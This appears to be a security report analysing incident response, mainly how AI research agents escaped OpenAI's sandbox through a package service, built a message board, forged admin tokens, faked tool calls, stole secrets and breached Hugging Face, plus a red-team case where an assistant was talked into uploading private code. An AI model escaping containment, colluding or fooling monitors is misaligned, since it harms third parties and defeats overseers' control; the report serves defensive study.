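Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to find a file in her company's document service. The agent's application already has proof that she signed in through the company's identity provider. The exchange then has three steps:

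1. The application sends that proof to the identity provider and asks for access to the document service on her behalf.
2. If company policy allows it, the identity provider returns a signed statement naming the employee, the application and the service. The technical name for the statement is an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
3. The application presents the statement to the document service, which checks the signature and issues an access token.

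Cross App Access sends permission to obtain a token, whereas Shared Signals sends a warning about access that already exists. The identity provider, the agent's application and the document service must all support Cross App Access. From one place, an administrator can then see which agents have access to which services and refuse further requests. However, an access token the service has already issued may still work until it expires.

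Okta, which sells Cross App Access, acknowledges that the product currently covers only services that share one identity provider. It calls access across separate organisations an open problem for the industry. Okta does not report how many applications support Cross App Access, so its adoption in 2026 is harder to judge than that of Shared Signals.

### Would either have shortened the incident?

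Neither would have done much about the main theft, because a warning system only helps once someone has noticed the attack. The theft took place between 8 and 18 August, and Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August, according to CyberScoop.

If Salesloft had sent Google a warning through Shared Signals on 20 August, Google could have revoked the Drift Email tokens that day instead of around 28 August. But Salesloft believed at the time that only the Salesforce connections were at risk, so it would have had no reason to send one. The warning would also have come too late to prevent the email access that Google reported, which took place on 9 August.

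Notifying Cloudflare promptly could have removed its three-day wait, but even if it had replaced the 104 API tokens three days sooner, it would have finished at least six days after the export. A standard message that a session had ended would not have been enough on its own, because Cloudflare had no reason to search its support cases for credentials until it knew someone had copied them.

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) goes further, arguing that a standard method of token revocation could have cut off a stolen token "instantly" across all connected applications. This might be true once someone knows which tokens the attackers hold and every application accepts the revocation. In August 2025, it took eight days after the first revocation to establish that the attackers held tokens for services other than Salesforce.

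With Cross App Access, each customer could have blocked Drift in one place, its identity provider, instead of revoking keys service by service, provided the connected services supported the method. Hundreds of customers would still have had to learn of the problem and act separately. The method also suits Drift poorly because it relies on an employee's sign-in, while a website chat agent answers anonymous visitors when no employee may be present. If attackers had taken the sign-in proofs and secrets that Drift used to request access, they might have obtained new tokens until each customer's identity provider refused the requests.

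An older, simpler control stopped the attackers at Okta, which had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. When the attackers tried a stolen Drift token from a different address, Salesforce refused it, although the token had not yet been revoked. Okta is reporting its own success, but its account fits the other evidence, since Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of addresses and the attackers used others. The FBI also recommends such restrictions.

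Okta says that many online services do not offer this control, and that setting it up for Salesforce took significant effort because employees also had to connect through approved addresses. The attackers had also been inside Drift's AWS environment. If they had sent their requests through Drift's own servers, the requests could have come from an approved address, and the control would not have blocked them.

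## How OpenAI detected and stopped its own agents, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox through a shared package service and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the agents, machines, accounts and models, so it could have stopped the agents by itself, unlike Cloudflare and the other customers in the Drift theft, who depended on several companies to revoke tokens. OpenAI began stopping the agents on 19 July, 22 days after its monitoring first raised an alert.

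The fullest account of the response is OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the company is still explaining its own failure.

### The test and the package service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in isolated containers without direct internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. The agents got the software packages they needed from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies for later requests.

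Artifactory was a weak point because the agents could reach it and it could reach the internet. In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for each other there, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. They also found a way to make Artifactory fetch web pages for them.

The agents could leave notes for each other using only the permissions for installing packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Artifactory kept a record of what the agents requested, so one agent could ask for a page with an invented name and others could read the name. Permission to read from a shared cache can thus also let an agent write to it, which a company might overlook when it reviews an agent's permissions.

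### Three alerts

OpenAI's monitoring raised three alerts about the agents' activity.

| Date | Alert | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open network connections | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | Trouble at Artifactory, which had stopped working late on 4 July | An unauthorised administrator account, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings | Took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
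| 19 July | Unusual identity-related API calls linked to Artifactory's roles | Agents had taken control of Artifactory and were moving through the research environment | Stopped the tests and began the investigation that found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the early signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and responders traced the activity to the right test, but the on-call staff misjudged it and advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents had already gained administrator access to Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, but by OpenAI's account, responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

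OpenAI also had an earlier warning from its own staff, rather than from an alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. They treated the incident as a break-in at Artifactory and fixed the weakness they had found. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, but nobody had set out to stop the agents from communicating.

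The repair lasted less than two days. The rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached an outside website through it. That afternoon, agents set up a new message board. OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face in the meantime.

### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI had deliberately given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential. This saved the work of issuing and tracking a credential for each run, but it made a misbehaving agent harder to identify and cut off.

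As with the service account in Okta's example, the log would show the same identity for every run that used the credential. An investigator would have to identify the responsible run another way, such as by the address of the container that sent each request. That address would be misleading if the agent had gained control of another machine and sent its requests from there.

Revoking the credential would have stopped all of those runs from getting packages. OpenAI does not say whether this influenced the decision on 27 June. On 5 July, OpenAI took the whole Artifactory deployment offline, which affected every workload that used it, whether or not its agent had done anything wrong.

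OpenAI intended the shared credential for reading packages, but a flaw in Artifactory let an agent exchange it for an administrator token. Any workload with the credential could have done the same.

After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable route. The agents then found that Artifactory accepted some requests without a credential, and they used such requests to build the new message board. On 9 July, they also obtained anonymous tokens valid for a year, but their later attempts to gain administrator access failed. Revoking a credential doesn't block a request that the service accepts without one, so a defender should test whether the old request now fails.

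An investigator can learn even less from anonymous requests than from shared credentials. METR instead traced the messages by taking a random sample of 100 and searching the transcripts of about 1,300 agents for the action that wrote each one. From this, it estimated that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The method depended on OpenAI having kept a transcript of each agent's reasoning and actions, and would not have worked with service logs alone.

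A separate credential for each run would have made it easier to stop a single suspicious run on 27 June, though it would not have fixed the flaws in Artifactory.

### Why revoking tokens fails when someone holds the signing key

On 13 July, agents gained the ability to run commands inside Artifactory and stole the key it used to sign tokens. They could then make themselves administrators without signing in.

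Artifactory's administrator tokens were JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed tokens, and used a signature method called RS256. The issuer signs the token's contents with a private key, and a service checks the signature with the matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, contents)

valid = Verify(public key, contents, signature)

The check proves only that someone with the private key signed those exact contents. It cannot show whether the signer was Artifactory or an agent with a copy of the key.

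If a defender adds a forged administrator token's identification number to a list of revoked tokens, the agent can sign a copy with a new number in a fraction of a second. The service accepts the copy because its number is not on the list. The defender can't list all the forged tokens in advance, because the issuer did not make them and has no record of them. Short expiry times don't help either, because the agent chooses the expiry time.

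The defender has to make the service stop trusting the old public key. Every token signed with the old private key then fails, including those used by legitimate programs, which need new ones. The defender also has to close the attacker's route to the private key before creating a new one, because an agent that can still run commands inside Artifactory could read the replacement.

On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents based on a different model found the stolen key material, the means to decrypt it and a program for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left all of this in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without signing in. The new agents forged an administrator token, and Artifactory still accepted it six days after the original theft. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep a program running in Artifactory, because they could make new administrator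 credentials whenever they wanted.

Ending the original agents' processes would therefore not have ended the access they had gained. In its account of the response, OpenAI says it rebuilt the affected systems and later removed Artifactory from the research environment, but it doesn't mention replacing the signing key. Removing Artifactory should have the same effect in that environment as replacing the key, because no service remains there to accept the forged tokens.

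The agents had also forged a token in June, but without the key, so its signature was invalid. Because of a fault, Artifactory's token-refresh process still returned a properly signed administrator token. Blocking that process was the right repair in June, but it could not have stopped agents that could sign tokens themselves.

### From the alert to the first shutdown

After the alert on 19 July, responders took more than five hours to connect the unusual calls to ExploitGym and begin stopping the runs. During that time, the agents gained much wider access.

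| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath Artifactory's container | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the active ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
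| 00:55, 20 July | OpenAI deletes the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The 956 secrets included Artifactory's master keys and the credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents interfered with the sensors, but an attacker with these credentials might be able to interfere with them, which would make their later readings less trustworthy.

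OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July without identifying whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI had asked the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the following day.

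### Containment on 20 July

By this time the agents had programs running on several machines, accounts in Artifactory and copies of data outside OpenAI. They also controlled a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes software manages together to run containers. The table groups OpenAI's measures by what they acted on. OpenAI took most of them on 20 July, but some began the evening before and the rebuilding took longer.

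| Target | Measures |
|---|---|
| Machines | Ended six pods (groups of containers) that the models had created; wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised; started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage |
| Identities | Removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created; revoked affected credentials |
| Network | At first, denied all outbound access from research workloads; cut their private links to OpenAI's web-page service; prevented the creation of new entry points from the internet |
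| Artifactory | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages; blocked two attack routes; cut off research workloads, then removed the service from their environment |
| The test | Stopped active ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones |

OpenAI's report gives exact numbers for the accounts and pods but few details about credentials. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on 19 July. Neither source states how many there were or whether OpenAI replaced all 956 secrets. Replacing them matters because agents had already read them, and an agent could have copied a secret to the outside storage account before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI also worked to preserve the files in that account and then remove them from public view.

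Preserving evidence was also important, because wiping a machine removes the attacker's traces along with its programs. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face through the saved files from the outside account, and METR later worked from a copy of the message board collected on 20 July.

OpenAI also required every research workload to run in a micro virtual machine, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Containers on one machine share a kernel, and on 19 July agents escaped from a container by exploiting a known kernel fault. In a micro virtual machine, the same fault would give an agent control only of that virtual machine. This barrier is stronger but not complete. On 9 July, agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox and then used Artifactory to get out.

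### Shutting down the models

A company that buys access to an agent can stop the agent's process or revoke its credentials, but it can't withdraw the model. OpenAI was able to withdraw the model, which took longer than the rest of the containment.

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using this family of models and locked the weights, the files that contain the trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version that had been receiving little traffic.

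The late discovery resembles the problem of finding every copy of a stolen credential, because researchers save many versions of a model during training and each copy can run in a different experiment. OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and ended researchers' access to it. METR could not run the model during its investigation either.

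OpenAI withdrew the research model, which was the main source of the attack, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. METR estimates that about 5% of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version has safeguards that were missing from the test, and OpenAI says these sharply reduce attempts to break into infrastructure.

### The case for independent, overlapping controls

OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked it as intended. The agent then connected through Artifactory, which the rules allowed to access the internet. The sandbox and the network rules were not independent barriers because both had an opening for Artifactory.

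Identity and network controls can also depend on each other, because an attacker with the right stolen credentials can change the network rules. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to machines inside a network. These potentially exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to outside connections. OpenAI says it is adding controls to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries, as well as separate isolation for the sandbox and the wider cluster.

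Some invented numbers show why independence matters and why it may not be enough. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of getting past a control. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Suppose there is a second control that is equally hard to beat and has no weakness in common with the first. If the agents work alone, one agent must beat both, and the chance that any of them does so falls to about 0.12%. But if they share what they learn, one agent can beat the first control and another can beat the second, so the chance that both are beaten is about 70% × 70%, or 49%.

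METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the period it studied and shared credentials and techniques there. This sharing made OpenAI's combined layers of defense weaker than they would have been against isolated agents. Preventing communication between agents is therefore a security control in itself. So is a fast response, because it can remove the first agent's discovery before others build on it.

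More layers would not have corrected the responders' decision on 27 June to let the test continue despite a valid alert. OpenAI also said in July that its stricter controls would slow its research, and it later delayed a large training run.

### The planned monitoring

OpenAI plans to add sources of alerts and set stricter rules for responding to them. All research environments will have to meet the same minimum standard for monitoring identities, networks and the systems that manage workloads. OpenAI will put more sensors on individual machines to detect agents gaining extra privileges. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys designed to raise an alert when an intruder touches them. For example, an agent that used a fake credential would reveal itself, because no legitimate program needs that credential.

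The largest change is to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines a model's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI already used it for many training runs and for most of its internal coding agents, but not for the tests in this incident. The company now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers, and wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

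Under this rule, responders need proof of a false alarm to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. The 27 June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause. If the rule had also covered the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

Responders can meet that deadline only if they know what to pause. The alert on 19 July concerned Artifactory's roles, and OpenAI connected it to ExploitGym later. OpenAI is developing tools to halt tests by type of workload, agent or task, which would let responders stop a whole group before identifying the individual run. Separate credentials for each run would let them pause a single run.

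### Would the new monitoring have caught the agents?

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a test of this estimate.

The estimate is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly in text that a monitor could read. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered its goal. METR found many agents interested in disguising their actions but saw no similar interest in disguising their reasoning. Future models may describe their plans less openly, and a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real motive.

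OpenAI also improved the monitor after the incident, using what it learned about these behaviours. A detector tuned on a known attack usually does better on that attack than on a new one. OpenAI does not say how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged. If the monitor raised hundreds of false alarms a day, staff might start to dismiss them, or the 30-minute rule might pause so much work that researchers pressed for exceptions.

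A page also does not guarantee a response. People investigated the 27 June alert, but the break-in at Hugging Face still happened two weeks later. An extra day's warning would have helped only if the new rule had been in force and staff had followed it.

The records may not be fully reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked a tool call, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases it found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, although OpenAI was discussing training and its statement may not cover the same runs. Kernel-level monitoring from outside the sandbox could provide a separate record to compare with the transcript.

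### Outside checks and later incidents

METR's investigation is the main independent source on the agents' behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they warn that this analysis contained mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

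The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the takeover of its own systems after 13 July. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* noted that there was no public outside assessment of that takeover. The times and numbers for OpenAI's containment therefore come from OpenAI's own account.

On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts at other services during the incident, and for a few more accounts in other tests. By 25 September, it had notified dozens of outside organisations about unwanted activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face break-in the most severe case.

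A later escape may have tested the new response rules. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November. According to the complaint, an agent left its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape but still relied on people to stop it, which took far longer than 30 minutes.

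That same week, OpenAI announced an agreement to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems, which may produce independent evidence on the monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess both alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

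## How Hugging Face detected and removed the same agents

Hugging Face had less control over the agents than OpenAI did. Hugging Face could not stop the models or the test, and the agents launched their attack from a machine that belonged to another company. It could only remove the agents from its own systems and invalidate the credentials they had stolen.

Hugging Face published two accounts of the attack. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, is the initial announcement, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), from 27 July, is a much more detailed technical timeline. According to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents apparently targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the solutions to their test. They left OpenAI through Artifactory and entered Hugging Face through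 a worker, a program that processes the datasets users upload. They spent about two and a half days inside.

### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face collects security records from its machines and services. A language model separates likely attacks from routine noise in the resulting alerts, and the system looks for related alerts. Suppose that one evening a dataset worker starts an unfamiliar program, a storage service requests new tokens and an unknown device joins the internal network. An analyst might reasonably ignore any one of these events, but if all three trace back to the same machine, the most likely explanation is an intruder. Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion by correlating signals this way, but its disclosure does not list the signals or give the model's error rate.

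Hugging Face's software recognised an attack but did not rate it as urgent enough to call anyone. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells identity security software, quotes Hugging Face's admission that its tools "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team". *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services company noze, says instead that the signals were never combined into one picture during the attack. Hugging Face's own words support Delinea's account.

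Delinea and noze give these times for the agents' progress:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 10:10 | The agents read the worker's own cluster token |
| 19:53 | They gain full control of the machine beneath the worker |
| 20:23 to 21:32 | They read the cluster's stored secrets |
| 21:23 | They join the internal network |
| 22:43 | They gain full control of two clusters |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after staff cut the agents' network access |

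Almost 40 hours passed between the takeover of the two clusters and the last action. Neither Delinea nor noze says when the first alert appeared, so it is unclear how much of that time paging staff promptly would have saved. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests staff acted on the Monday.

Hugging Face says a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. This helps only if the software rates the alert as severe, which it failed to do in July. OpenAI's first alert did reach its staff, but they misjudged it.

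### Two stolen credentials with different limits

The worker ran in a pod on a Kubernetes node, one of the machines in a cluster. This node was an AWS virtual server, which gets temporary credentials for its role from a local address called the instance metadata service. Nothing stopped a pod from reaching that address, so the agents read the node's credentials.

These credentials were of little use in AWS. Delinea reports that the role's policy blocked every request to change something. The agents sent the destructive requests as dry runs, in which AWS checks the caller's permission without making the change, so they were testing what they were allowed to do. Delinea also counts 84 denied operations on the credential store and cluster keys.

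But Kubernetes has its own permissions, and the cluster accepted the same AWS credentials as proof that the agents were the node. As the node, they could request tokens for the storage driver, a program that connects pods to storage. The driver's permissions were much too broad. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that they included creating pods anywhere in the cluster. Hugging Face had no policy to reject pods with full access to the machine they run on, so the agents created one and took over the node. They could then read the cluster's stored secrets, including one production object that held 136 keys.

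One of those keys belonged to a connector, an internal service that gives access to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had used the same connector credential on several clusters and bound it to system:masters, a Kubernetes group with unrestricted control. One request gave the agents the address and certificate of every cluster behind the service. They gained full control of two clusters within one second, then reached most of the others that accepted the credential.

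Least privilege therefore worked in AWS, even on a Saturday when nobody was responding to the alert. It did not stop the agents from using the node's identity in a second system with looser rules.

A separate credential for each cluster, limited to the connector's tasks, would have given a thief access to only one cluster per stolen credential. This would have helped less if Hugging Face had stored all the credentials in the same object, because one read would have exposed them all.

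Delinea concludes that detection ended the attack and that permissions limited the damage until then. Delinea sells products for managing permissions, and its emphasis on credentials plays down the software flaws that let the agents into the worker. Still, the facts it relies on come from Hugging Face and support its conclusion. They also show that network restrictions limited the agents' access. Hugging Face's main production database accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses, and the agents' two attempts to reach it timed out.

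### An outside machine on the internal network

Another of the 136 keys was for Tailscale, a VPN service that joins a company's machines into a private network. Hugging Face used the key to let automated test machines join without a person signing in. The key was reusable, so anyone who had it could enrol more devices.

According to noze, the agents first enrolled the node they had taken over. The next day they connected from their base outside Hugging Face, a code-execution sandbox that Willison (2026) says was hosted by the cloud provider Modal. Tailscale, which runs the VPN service, reports 181 enrolled devices, and Delinea agrees. noze's summary of the same timeline describes the 181 as devices the agents reached, but Tailscale is better placed to know. The figure may overstate the number of separate machines, because the agents set the VPN software to keep its identity only in memory,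 so a restarted program would have had to enrol again.

The sandbox belonged to another company, so it had no Hugging Face endpoint sensor. Without one, Hugging Face could not see which programs the agents ran there or isolate the machine. The agents had also turned off the logs that the VPN software normally sends to Tailscale. Yet the VPN treated the sandbox as one of Hugging Face's test machines and let it connect to the internal network used for building and testing software.

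Defenders have to look for such a machine from the other end of the connection. The VPN's device list can show an unexpected enrolment, and network flow logs can show which machines the new device contacted. Revoking the enrolment key stops further devices from joining, but devices already enrolled have their own keys, so defenders also have to remove them from the network.

Tailscale says nobody found or exploited a flaw in its product, and it blames the long-lived key. It proposes a credential broker, which would have kept the 136 keys out of the agents' reach. Tailscale recently bought a company that makes one and admits that most of its customers have not looked at the product yet. It also suggests workload identity federation, in which a machine proves its identity through its cloud provider and receives short-lived access, so there is no stored key to steal. That should have kept the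 outside sandbox off the network, though it might not have stopped the hijacked node, which could have presented a genuine identity.

Like the VPN key, the node's AWS credentials worked from places where they should not have. Delinea notes that the agents used them from addresses at two outside hosting companies. Hugging Face has since promised to restrict more tightly which networks credentials can be used from, and to flag tokens used from unexpected networks. This kind of control protected Okta's Salesforce data from the stolen Drift tokens.

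### Finding out what the agents had taken

To decide which credentials to revoke, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had read, so it combined its own logs with logs the agents had left in the outside sandbox. Its interactive replay of the incident contains 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups. Some took place outside Hugging Face's systems. The 3,779 on the first day mainly concern the escape from OpenAI and the agents' own communications.

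Few of the actions were decisive. Delinea finds that only 271 of them, or 1.5%, belong to the three phases in which the agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. An analyst reading log entries at random would have to read about 65, on average, to find one of those actions.

Hugging Face therefore used language models to put the events in order, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the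 company.

Hugging Face recommends having such a model tested and ready before an incident. A company should still check the model's results, since METR found mistakes in the work of the AI agents it used to analyse OpenAI's transcripts.

An early, simple search of the captured traffic missed most of the secrets in it because the agents had split, scrambled and compressed much of the data they sent out. When investigators reproduced the agents' encoding, they recovered about four times as many secrets as the first search had. If Hugging Face had revoked only the credentials from that first search, about three-quarters of the credentials it eventually found would have kept working.

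The investigation found limited damage. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets of solutions to security tests. They read an internal database but did not change it. They also gained permission to change code in internal repositories, but a review found no unauthorised changes.

These findings come mainly from the victim, and noze was still waiting for independent confirmation when it published its summary. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, provides some outside evidence. It describes a threat intelligence system that had automatically catalogued two public repositories where the agents stored files. The system listed 544 items and retrieved 510. The uploads span eight and a half hours from Saturday afternoon, including the takeover of the clusters, but cover only a small part of the campaign.

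Outside researchers published a broader investigation in September, also based on public traces. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's Slack, a workplace chat service, for information about their test. Such access can complicate a response, because staff may use the same chat to plan the intruder's removal.

### Cleaning the machines and replacing the credentials

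Hugging Face acted on both its machines and its credentials.

| Target | Measures |
|---|---|
| The way in | Fixed the flaws in dataset processing |
| Machines | Rebuilt the compromised nodes; wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution |
| Cluster rules | Blocked pods from the instance metadata service; tightened the rules for creating pods |
| Credentials | Replaced VPN keys, AWS keys, database passwords and token-signing keys, even on clusters the agents never reached |
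| The connector | Shut it down and began building a new one |

Rebuilding the nodes would not have been enough because the agents could still use their stolen credentials from other machines. They could have used the VPN key to get back in from the sandbox. They also had a signing key and had already used it to make valid tokens, although investigators saw them use those tokens only to read the agents' own private datasets.

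Replacing the credentials would not have been enough either. The agents had spread across eleven nodes and set up their programs to restart automatically. Because they controlled these machines, they could have read the new credentials as soon as the nodes received them. Even clean machines with new credentials would have remained exposed if Hugging Face had not fixed the dataset flaws, because another malicious upload could have made a worker reveal its new secrets. A defender should first fix the flaws that let the agents in and cut off the agents' connections, then put new credentials only on rebuilt machines.

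According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one route. For example, when Hugging Face's network blocked direct outbound traffic, the agents relayed it through a public web-proxy app hosted on Hugging Face. Closing the routes one at a time would have given the agents time to find others.

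Delinea describes replacing credentials as the largest burden of the incident. It argues that when long-lived keys are shared and stored together, a company cannot prove which ones an intruder did not access, so it has to replace them all. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

### Which stages a device sensor can detect

After the incident, Elastic matched the published accounts against the detection rules in its products. Some of these rules use records from the device, while others need Kubernetes or AWS audit logs.

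| Stage | Device rules | Cloud log rules |
|---|---|---|
| Running code in the worker | The worker starts an unexpected shell or download program | None listed |
| Collecting credentials | A program reads a token file or searches for secrets | None listed |
| Moving through the cluster | Limited: a command-line program contacts the cluster directly | Requests for new tokens, reads of many secrets, creation of a pod with full machine access |
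| Using AWS credentials elsewhere | None | The same credential appears from several addresses or an unfamiliar network |
| Sending data out | A program encodes data and then connects, or contacts a file-sharing site | None listed |
| Joining the VPN | The VPN program appears to create a tunnel | None listed |

The device rules are most useful on the worker, before the agents have credentials they can use elsewhere. Even there, the rules may have missed the first theft, in which the agents made the worker read its own secrets and return them as if they were part of a dataset. No new program started, so a rule that looks for unexpected programs would have had nothing to detect.

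No device rule could detect the use of a stolen credential on an outside machine. The VPN rule, for example, could have raised an alert on the hijacked node if Elastic's sensor was installed there, but not in the outside sandbox.

The mapping is weaker evidence than a test. Elastic wrote it knowing how the attack had worked, and its demonstration replayed the intrusion with mock data. Elastic does not claim to cover every variation the agents tried or agent software built to evade its rules.

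More rules would also have produced more alerts. Elastic warns that attacks by agents cause a spike in alerts, and it offers a language model that combines them into a single account of the attack. Hugging Face already had a similar system, which produced a correct result, but that result did not reach the on-call team. More device rules or cloud logs would not have fixed that failure.

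## Tests in which agents misused access they had been given

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a sandbox and stole credentials. An agent can cause harm without doing either, by using access its owner gave it in a way the owner never intended. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure like OpenAI's.

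In an authority failure, the device is intact and the credentials are valid, so EDR and sign-in checks may have nothing to flag. Security testers, a UK government institute and a company with a malfunctioning accounting agent encountered examples in 2026.

### Private code on an approved site

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026) draws on the firm's investigations and security tests. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes one of the tests, in which Mandiant's testers targeted an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories and its automated build and release systems. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive private repositories and uploaded them to the testers'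 repository.

GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites. Help Net Security does not describe the company's other controls, but the usual ones would probably have allowed the upload too.

| Check | What it examines | Why the upload passes |
|---|---|---|
| EDR on the device | The process and its command | Copying and uploading code is the assistant's normal work |
| Egress control | The site's address | The company had approved GitHub |
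| The company's code permissions | The assistant's own credential | The assistant was allowed to read the repositories |
| GitHub's permissions | The testers' token | The token was valid for the testers' repository |

GitHub's check protects the destination from unwanted uploads but does not stop the company's code from leaving. The company's identity provider could not stop this either, because it had not issued the token.

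A check on the destination account would have refused the upload. A repository's address on GitHub includes the name of the account that owns it, so the company could allow an upload only if:

owner of the destination ∈ the company's own accounts

The testers' account is not in that set, so the answer is no, whatever story they tell the assistant.

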